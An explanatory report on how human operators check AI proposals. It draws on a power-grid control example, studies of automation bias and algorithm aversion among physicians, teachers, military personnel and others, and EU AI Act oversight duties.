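# Keeping operators able to question AI proposals: design, testing and training

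## What does it mean for an operator to question an AI proposal well?

AI systems now make proposals to people in control rooms, clinics and command posts. A proposal may be a diagnosis, a target, a plan or a single action. The operator is the person who decides whether to accept, change or reject the proposal, and who acts on the result. Lawmakers treat that decision as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The safeguard works only if the operator can tell wrong proposals from right ones and decides accordingly. This ability is the operator's critical capacity, which interface design, testing before release and training in service are all meant to preserve.

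Research on how well people oversee automated systems gives mixed results. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on work from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They found examples of operators catching system errors, but also evidence that people miss wrong outputs and override accurate ones.

### A proposal in a grid control room

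An operator might be monitoring a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances, when an alarm shows that one line is carrying more current than its rating allows. The current heats the line, which will disconnect automatically if the overload lasts. Its power would then move to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. An AI assistant proposes opening a particular breaker so that part of the power takes another route. The operator has minutes to accept, change or reject the proposal.

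Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by raising or lowering the output of power stations, limiting consumption, drawing on batteries or changing how the grid is connected. The last option is attractive because it costs almost nothing, as the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. An operator can disconnect or reconnect a line remotely, or split a substation so that the lines meeting there form two separate groups. But even a small test grid offers a large set of possible switching actions, according to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), and nobody can go through them by hand while a line heats up. A machine that searches them quickly is therefore useful, but its choice is hard to second-guess because the operator can't repeat the search.

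The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assistant as a use case that industry has proposed. Today, engineers mostly draw on experience to find remedies themselves, then check them in simulation. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room is GridOptions. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, whereas the imagined assistant offers one answer to accept or reject. Other developers are working towards more autonomy. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents an agent built on a large language model that diagnoses faults on simulated networks and carries out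 the repairs itself.

### What the operator needs

Critical capacity has four parts, and an operator can lack any one of them while having the rest.

The first is noticing that something may be wrong with the proposal. For example, the proposed route may run through a line that a maintenance crew is about to take out of service, or the assistant may have proposed an unusually drastic step for a mild overload. The screen may not mark the proposal as doubtful, so the operator has to be paying enough attention to notice the problem.

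The operator then needs the knowledge and data to check the suspicion. A switching action that fixes one problem can cause another elsewhere on the grid. In a demonstration in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, disconnecting a single line pushed the voltage at two other points of the simulated network to 1.07 and 1.09 times its nominal value, above the permitted maximum of 1.05. An operator could hardly see this by looking at the overloaded line alone. Checking for it takes a simulation of the whole network that accounts for current breaker positions, planned maintenance, forecasts of generation and demand, and the cooldown time before a piece of equipment can switch again.

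Operators also have limited time to question a proposal. Mussi and colleagues describe a Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose a power line will disconnect in twelve minutes and the switching takes three. The operator then has nine minutes to read the proposal, look up the state of the grid and run a simulation. Checking also competes with the operator's own work on the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

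Last, the operator needs the authority to refuse a proposal, in practice as well as on paper. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to give a person influence, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or doing something the workplace disregards by default. Refusal is a pseudo-option for a grid operator whose supervisor routinely reinstates rejected proposals.

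These four parts overlap with a more general scheme from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, and epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention and to follow through on a decision. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Noticing and checking fall mostly under epistemic access and self-control, and authority falls under causal power. Fitting intentions have no counterpart among the four parts, which assume that the operator wants to get it right. An interface cannot guarantee that, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes it more likely.

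On this account, the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, and effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning operator who had no real chance to check a proposal was neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for the outcome.

Separating the parts also shows which of them a given remedy can improve. A training course can add knowledge and perhaps help operators notice problems, but it cannot give them more time before a line disconnects or the authority to reject a proposal.

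### The names of the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong proposal. For example, the operator opens the breaker as the assistant suggests, and a second line overloads. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a different line approaches its limit, the assistant gives no warning, and the operator does not look.

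Researchers define automation bias differently. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute errors from both wrong and missing advice to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice. They treat failure to cope with missing advice as a sign of complacency, which is less careful monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. The difference matters when reading experiments, because one that tests only wrong proposals provides little evidence about how operators handle problems the system fails to flag.

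Over-reliance means accepting proposals that the operator should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting proposals that the operator should have accepted. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. For example, an operator may carefully check a wrong proposal against faulty measurements and accept it. This counts as over-reliance because of the result, but automation bias is the wrong diagnosis because the operator did not stop thinking.

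Under-reliance also has several sources. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list overconfidence in one's own ability, past errors by the machine, outputs that are hard to interpret and a general discomfort with automation. A settled tendency to reject good advice from a machine is called algorithm aversion. It is not new in industry. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

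### Why questioning fades

An operator who questions every proposal in the first week may question few later. The two main explanations for this decline involve different parts of the operator's critical capacity.

The first concerns attention. Besides judging proposals, a grid operator has to take calls from field crews and schedule outages. If the assistant is nearly always right, most checks turn up nothing, so the operator's attention shifts to the other tasks, which reliably need doing. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental studies and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention and affects teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training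 and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If that is still true, a rule that relies on a training course will not prevent it either.

On this account, the fading can look sensible to the operator and is no sign of laziness. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, nineteen checks in twenty confirm what the assistant proposed. But a good record may be a poor guide to the next case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of general-purpose AI as "jagged": leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. An assistant built only for grid control may behave differently. But if its performance is jagged too, an operator who has seen it solve fifty hard overloads correctly has less reason than it seems to approve its solution to an easy one without checking.

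Bainbridge gave the other account, which starts from the designer. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator to do whatever was too difficult to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. The operator therefore keeps the hardest tasks but loses the routine ones that used to provide practice. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge decays too, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

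She added that operators carry a mental picture of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been out of the loop and must act fast has no such picture and decides on minimal information. Advice from a computer does not solve this. In her view, people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking.

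Her most radical argument is that monitoring an automatic system is itself "an impossible task". Owners install the system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, a person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear what that verdict is worth.

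The argument is strongest where checking a decision means making it again. In the grid example, an operator with a good simulation and time to run it can check part of the decision without doing that. The simulation can test one proposed switching action without searching through all the others, and it will show whether the overload clears and whether a new one appears. It will not show whether a much better action existed or whether the forecast it used was sound.

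Parasuraman and Manzey's account rests on a review of experiments, whereas Bainbridge's is mostly reasoning from a modest number of earlier studies and concerns process plants and flight decks. Neither addresses today's AI systems. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different expectations. If attention is the problem, a fully skilled operator will still miss wrong proposals when busy. If lost practice is the problem, an operator may be unable to see what is wrong with a proposal even when giving it full attention. How much skills decline over months of work with AI needs to be measured.

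### Why scepticism alone is not the goal

It would be easy to conclude that operators should simply reject more. An invented example shows what is wrong with that. An assistant makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are right. Two operators each judge all of them. Two rates describe how each one does:

- The catch rate is the number of wrong proposals the operator rejects, divided by the number of all wrong proposals. Whatever it falls short of 100% is over-reliance.
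- The false-rejection rate is the number of right proposals the operator rejects, divided by the number of all right proposals. It measures under-reliance.

Operator A has a catch rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 2%. Operator B catches 70% and falsely rejects 8%.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected (of 50) | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 40 | 15 |
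| Right proposals rejected (of 950) | 19 | 76 |
| Errors in total | 59 | 91 |
| Harm, if accepting a wrong proposal costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 419 | 226 |
| Share of all proposals accepted | 97.1% | 88.9% |

A makes fewer errors than B but can still do more harm, so a manager who counted only errors could prefer the wrong operator. On the grid, an operator who rejects a right proposal has to find another remedy while the line heats up, perhaps by changing the output of power stations at some expense. An operator who accepts a wrong one may, in a bad case, start a chain of failures. If accepting a wrong proposal does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A does nearly twice as much harm as B.

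The factor of ten is an assumption, and the ranking depends on it. B does less harm than A only if accepting a wrong proposal is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The ranking also depends on how often the assistant errs. If the factor of ten and both operators' rates stay the same but the assistant improves until only 5 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, A's harm falls to about 60 and B's to about 95, because B still rejects 8% of the 995 good proposals. The two operators do equal harm when roughly 12 proposals in 1,000 are wrong. An operator whose habits suit one system can therefore be too suspicious of a more accurate successor.

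Operators do badly if they are equally suspicious of right and wrong proposals. An operator who rejected everything would accept no wrong proposals but do 950 units of harm, while one who accepted everything would do 500. B does better than A mainly because B is better at telling wrong proposals from right ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise, allows a rough estimate of how much harm this ability prevents. The estimate assumes that the operator feels some degree of suspicion about each proposal and rejects those above a threshold, and that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right proposals and one for wrong. A could then match B's catch rate of 70% by lowering the threshold, without getting better at telling the two apart, but would reject about a quarter of all right proposals, or about 233. The harm would come to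 383, slightly less than A's original 419 but far more than B's 226.

An overall acceptance rate shows none of this. B accepts 88.9% of proposals. A third operator who rejected 111 of the 1,000 at random would have the same rate, but would probably accept about 44 of the 50 wrong proposals and reject about 105 right ones, for a harm of about 550. The acceptance rate also does not show whether a proposal influenced the operator, who may have reached the same answer independently, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer, then count how often they switch to it. This isolates the machine's influence, but a switch may be for better or worse, so the researchers still need to measure reliance on right and wrong outputs separately.

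A questionnaire on trust measures an attitude, whereas reliance is an action. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the link between the two is not simple, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A grid operator may distrust the assistant but accept its proposal because only four minutes remain to decide. Another operator may trust it completely and still run the simulation every time because the procedure requires it.

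Calculating either rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong, whereas acceptance logs and questionnaires can be used without that knowledge. In live work, this is often unknown. Once an operator has rejected a proposed switching action and done something else, no one can observe what the proposed action would have done. Partly right proposals are also harder to score because an operator may keep the sound part and change the rest. The scorer then has to judge each part separately and decide beforehand what would count as a good correction.

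## Do professionals accept too many AI proposals or too few?

Experimenters choose the AI's proposals in advance, so unlike managers of live work, they can know which ones are wrong. They can also give many people the same case. Several teams published experiments with professionals in 2026, with conflicting results. Physicians and teachers failed to correct AI errors despite having evidence against them, whereas military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI.

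### Evidence that professionals accept too much

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from their own results that an AI had sorted patients wrongly. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

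The AI's labels carried no information. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the correct rating was 50. In Experiment 2, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1 (drug works equally well for both groups) | Experiment 2 (drug does nothing) |
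|---|---|---|
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating of the drug for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the physicians' own choices made the AI appear right. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, because fewer patients in the second group got the drug. This can't explain Experiment 2, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group regardless of treatment. Vinas and colleagues point to an illusion of causality for that result: when people often give a treatment and often see recovery, they tend to credit the treatment.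 Physicians who gave the useless drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also tended to rate it higher for them.

The physicians saw every outcome, but for only 60 patients each. In Experiment 1, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" and 17 "less sensitive" patients. Even if exactly 70% of both groups recovered and the physician kept a perfect tally, the 95% margin of error would allow for a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points. The physician would have reason to doubt the AI's labels but could not rule them out, and the physicians' ratings of the two groups differed by less than 20 points. Their belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. In Experiment 2, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. A perfect tally would have ruled out a benefit of more than about 23 points, yet the average ratings were 47 and 68.

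The experiments had no group that saw the same labels from a human source, so they cannot show that physicians believed the labels because an AI had produced them. An earlier version from 2025, which did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI, produced the same pattern among anonymous internet users. People may trust any classification they get, whatever its source. The physicians also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed that someone had.

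An experiment with teachers isolated the effect of the AI label. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A list on the screen showed which answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

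When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the distance under the human label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, the average distance was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. The lenient estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the harsh one, although a combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

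The label made less difference than the presence of a wrong mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. With the human label, teachers' marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one, even though teachers could see which answers were correct. Much of what looks like deference to AI in this experiment may therefore be deference to any mark already on the page.

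It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, and the study's statistical analysis links much of the label's effect to how competent the grader seemed. But the teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so they may have chosen their ratings partly to justify that mark. They also rated the AI as less competent than the human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

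Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after months of checking marks. The task was also much easier than real grading, where nobody gives teachers a list of the correct answers and the fair mark may be debatable. Goulas and colleagues note that uncertainty, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or judge more independently.

### Evidence that professionals accept too little

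Scholars of military law and ethics often assume that people who approve targets will rubber-stamp what an AI recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that these scholars rarely have evidence for this and overlook research suggesting that algorithm aversion is common when the stakes are high.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of a military AI decision-support system used for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They compared how willing participants were to approve a simulated strike when the information about the target came from the AI system and when it came from human intelligence officers.

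Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from an AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians or civilian property). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. They also tested features that explained the AI's recommendations. According to the abstract (reproduced in full in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026), these features reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and the human officers.

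These results show which source participants preferred, but preferring human sources is not necessarily under-reliance on AI. Participants who rejected a proposed strike were right to do so if it would have been unlawful or mistaken. Similarly, a rise in approvals after an explanation is an improvement only if the additional approvals went to sound recommendations.

The setting also limits what the experiments can show about war. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, calls the method an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Nobody would die if a participant chose badly, and participants who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual. The number of decisions matters too. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies a hundred legitimate targets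 in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. If complacency grows when other tasks compete for attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, someone who is wary when judging a few simulated strikes may become less wary when dozens of proposals arrive every day. Shereshevsky treats the findings with caution because they come from a single study with clear limitations.

### Both errors in the same people

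Radiologists also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The researchers traced the lack of improvement from AI to radiologists underweighting its predictions and wrongly treating them as statistically independent of their own information.

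A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading can become too confident. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the scan. On its own, the radiologist's reading would raise the odds to 3 to 1, and so would the AI's prediction. If the two were independent, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But both come from the same scan. If the radiologist and the AI are responding to exactly the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds no information and the probability remains 75%. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too sure of a diagnosis whenever the AI agrees, but may still give the AI too little weight when it disagrees.

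In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in one group, 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates and gave a final answer. In 1,440 such decisions, the players missed good suggestions (under-reliance, 3.9%) more often than bad ones misled them (over-reliance, 1.7%). Humans and AI systems together also did better than either did alone.

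Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when the players had started with a wrong answer and one of the AI teammates agreed with it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It also shows that operators can be hard to classify as too trusting or too sceptical. A team that sides with an AI that shares its mistake over one that has the right answer relies too much on the first and too little on the second. The errors came partly from the AI systems, because the confidence an AI reported was almost useless for telling who was right when it and the players disagreed.

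Trivia players are experts in a game where a wrong answer harms no one, and the question writers made the questions difficult for both people and machines. The balance between accepting too many proposals and accepting too few could therefore be quite different for operators who use a single accurate system.

### Do results from lay participants carry over?

Much of the research on automation bias uses participants who would never do the task in their jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 41 papers on explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output or show how they work. Only twelve of the papers tested a system with the experts it was meant for.

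They then asked why, by their count, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. These workers had no stake in what they judged, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and no special knowledge of it. Two more studies recruited people with relevant knowledge, including medical students, but gave them tasks that were not part of their work. Another three gave experts a task that matched their real work, and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. These groups add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are only approximate. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts with suitable tasks.

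In their view, the likely explanation is motivation. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and the quickest way is to accept the AI's answer. Someone testing a tool for their own job has a reason to check its answers. If so, laboratory results with lay participants overstate how readily professionals defer to AI at work.

The comparison can't settle this, because the tasks differed along with the participants. In most of the studies that found automation bias, people had to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may lead them to lean more on the AI. Counting studies also ignores their size. Experts are harder to recruit than crowd workers, and a small study may fail to detect a real effect. A better test would be to give experts and lay people the same task and pay both for accuracy.

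The physician experiments come closer to such a test, since the physicians did largely the same task as earlier internet users and made the same mistakes. But the disease and the drug were invented, so medical knowledge was of little use, and the physicians had no patient histories. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only medical qualification, not specific expertise in weighing evidence or judging AI systems. Their results show that being a doctor does not protect someone from a misleading label, but they are much weaker evidence of how a specialist would treat a familiar disease.

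The Greek teachers were doing something much closer to their usual work, and the AI label still affected them. The effect was modest, at 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, which fits the survey's finding that automation bias is weaker in such conditions. The label had a clear effect on teachers who reported high technological literacy and on those with postgraduate degrees, but no clear effect on teachers with low technological literacy or only a bachelor's degree. The differences between these subgroups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that confidence with technology makes someone a better checker.

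### What may account for the split

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Vinas and colleagues compared physicians' judgements with the truth, while Shereshevsky and colleagues compared reactions to an AI with reactions to human officers. Both results could hold for the same person, since an officer might trust an AI less than a colleague and still approve too many of its bad recommendations. The targeting experiments therefore give little reason to think that military operators would catch an AI's errors, though they do count against the claim that people defer to a recommendation simply because a machine produced it.

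High stakes may also make operators more cautious. In the targeting experiments, participants preferred human sources most clearly when expected collateral damage was high. They could see that harm before they decided, and accepting the recommendation would directly cause it. The harm was less obvious to the physicians. A "less sensitive" patient might fail to recover without an effective drug, but the physician never saw whether the drug would have helped.

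Visible harm can't be the whole explanation, though, because an unfairly low mark plainly harms a student, yet teachers deferred more to the AI when its marks were too low. Perhaps people are more willing to follow a machine when its advice seems strict or cautious. A low mark looks rigorous, but a strike is drastic, so rejecting it is the cautious choice. This would fit both results, but none of these experiments tested it. An experimenter could test it by having the same targeting system sometimes recommend against a strike that human officers support.

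Feedback seems to help only if the operator can learn from it. The trivia teams saw which AI teammates had answered correctly and could choose different ones in later rounds. Their error rate on the questions they answered with AI suggestions fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament, though they may also have become more used to the format. The physicians got feedback after every patient but learned little. The teams could see whether each answer was right, but a single recovery gives almost no evidence about a drug when many patients recover without it. The physicians would have had to compare four recovery rates, with and without the drug in each group, and their own choices determined how many patients each rate was based on. A power grid operator faces a similar problem, because a line that stays within its limit after a switching action might have done so anyway.

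The experiments also differed in how easily participants could detect an error. The teachers could work out the fair mark in seconds but did not fully correct the error, which suggests that people may have everything they need to find an error and still not act on it. The physicians could discover the problem only by combining evidence from many patients, and even a careful record would have left them unsure about the AI's labels. The military personnel were more willing to accept the AI's recommendations when they had more detailed information. This suggests that some of their reluctance came from being unable to check the recommendations. Operators who cannot assess a proposal can only go by how much they trust its source, and that trust can be too high in one profession and too low in another.

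## What do laws and official guidance require?

Official texts on human oversight mostly require developers to build certain features and require organisations to train their staff. They rarely require anyone to show that operators then catch wrong proposals. US licensing of nuclear reactor operators is an exception because it includes regular performance tests.

The European Union's AI Act divides its duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The Act calls both of these companies "operators". It has no such name for the person at the screen, who is simply someone to whom the deployer has assigned oversight. Three of its articles matter most for critical capacity:

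| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| 26 | Deploying organisation | Assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |
| 4 | Both, for all AI systems | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025; weaker version since 27 July 2026 |

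The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The December 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

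Even then, a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date will be exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install an assistant in 2027 and run it for years without having to meet Article 14.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many industrial systems count as high-risk. The definition excludes systems that only optimise performance or assist users and have no bearing on safety, but it covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that proposes remedies for overloaded power lines would probably be covered, although its developer might describe it as a tool for optimising the network.

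### Duties on the developer

Article 14, in the wording that DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces, requires developers to give high-risk systems interface tools that let people oversee them effectively during use. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the paragraph that spells this out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
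- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The second item requires the developer only to enable people to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, not to prevent them from doing so. A developer might claim to comply by putting a warning on the screen, even if operators went on accepting the same wrong proposals. Experiments on training can test whether such awareness changes behaviour.

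Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between developers and deployers. The developer must enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many proposals each person must judge per hour and what other work they do. If competing tasks reduce people's attention, the deployer therefore controls much of the cause.

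Article 14 could still support a demand for proof that oversight works. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which arguably means that they catch its errors, and the Act requires developers to assess their oversight measures in the technical documentation. But the article does not set a minimum catch rate or prescribe a test with operators. Technical standards could do both, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to request the missing standards without undue delay.

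The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each checker independently missed 30% of false matches, only 9% would get past both. But both checkers look at the same two faces and know that the system has matched them, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and more than 9% would probably get through.

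Some developers may face a different version of Article 14. For AI in certain products, the Commission can limit Article 14's requirements where other EU safety law offers at least equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by August 2027. In civil aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26's duty to assign trained overseers, although aviation has its own rules on training.

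The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detailed advice on interfaces in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper is not binding and does not interpret the law. It recommends that the system hand over control early enough for a person to think about the case and react. Designers should avoid both showing too much information and simplifying it so far that the operator can no longer judge the output. Even the colour used to display a decision can encourage people to accept it hastily.

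The EDPS also wants systems to detect cases they can't handle. For example, a welfare system that finds a conflict between declared income and other records should alert a person instead of forcing the case into a standard category. This would help with omission errors, which an override button doesn't address, but only if the system detects its own limits, and the EDPS warns against assuming that it will. The paper also recommends confidence scores and reasons for each output, but acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance.

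### Duties on the organisation that uses the system

Article 26 covers more of what an operator needs than Article 14 does. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (full text in the European Commission's *Article 26*).

The article does not mention time. An inspector could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to check a proposal, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could train a radiologist thoroughly and give them formal authority to disagree with the AI, but schedule so many scans that they have no time to do so.

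Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, report risks and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties do not measure how well people oversee the system, because logs alone do not show what share of its errors those people catch.

Article 4 is broader because it covers every AI system and also applies to developers' own staff. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus instead requires them to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones.

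The earlier version did not require a test either. According to the National Law Review, the Commission advised organisations to document their measures but said they did not need external certification. The amendment removed a standard that a regulator might have tried to enforce. An organisation still has to consider its staff's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the system, so showing everyone the same slides might not be enough.

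The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged, so despite the weaker Article 4, anyone who oversees a high-risk system will still need the "necessary competence". But until December 2027 at the earliest, Article 4 is the only one of these three duties in force.

The EDPS says good training would teach operators how the system works, where it fails and which errors matter most. It would also show them examples of wrong recommendations, with instructions on how to respond, and have them practise using the procedures and tools for rejecting an output. A bank's fraud system annoys customers when it blocks legitimate payments, but a missed breast cancer can be fatal, so operators in the two jobs need different degrees of suspicion. For judgements with no objectively correct answer, such as whether a comment is toxic, operators need criteria for a good decision.

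According to the EDPS, training will achieve little in a workplace that discourages staff from using it. The EDPS recommends stable contracts, fair wages, healthy hours, enough time for each review, and freedom to override the system without fear of punishment. Its examples show how employers can stop staff from using authority they formally have. Advisers in Polish job centres were allowed to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but many sent them out without a proper review because managers set volume targets.

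Of the European texts, the EDPS guidance comes closest to requiring proof that oversight works. It defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm and improving decisions, and recommends regular external audits of how far operators rely on a system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to look further, but like any acceptance rate, it does not show whether officers rejected the recommendations that were wrong.

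The EDPS also suggests planting deliberate errors, which would produce better evidence. Airport security systems, for example, sometimes insert an image of a fictional weapon into an X-ray scan, then tell the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS presents seeded errors mainly as a way to keep people attentive, but they also directly measure how many errors people catch, because the organisation knows the right answers. Designing a fair test of this kind is a separate problem.

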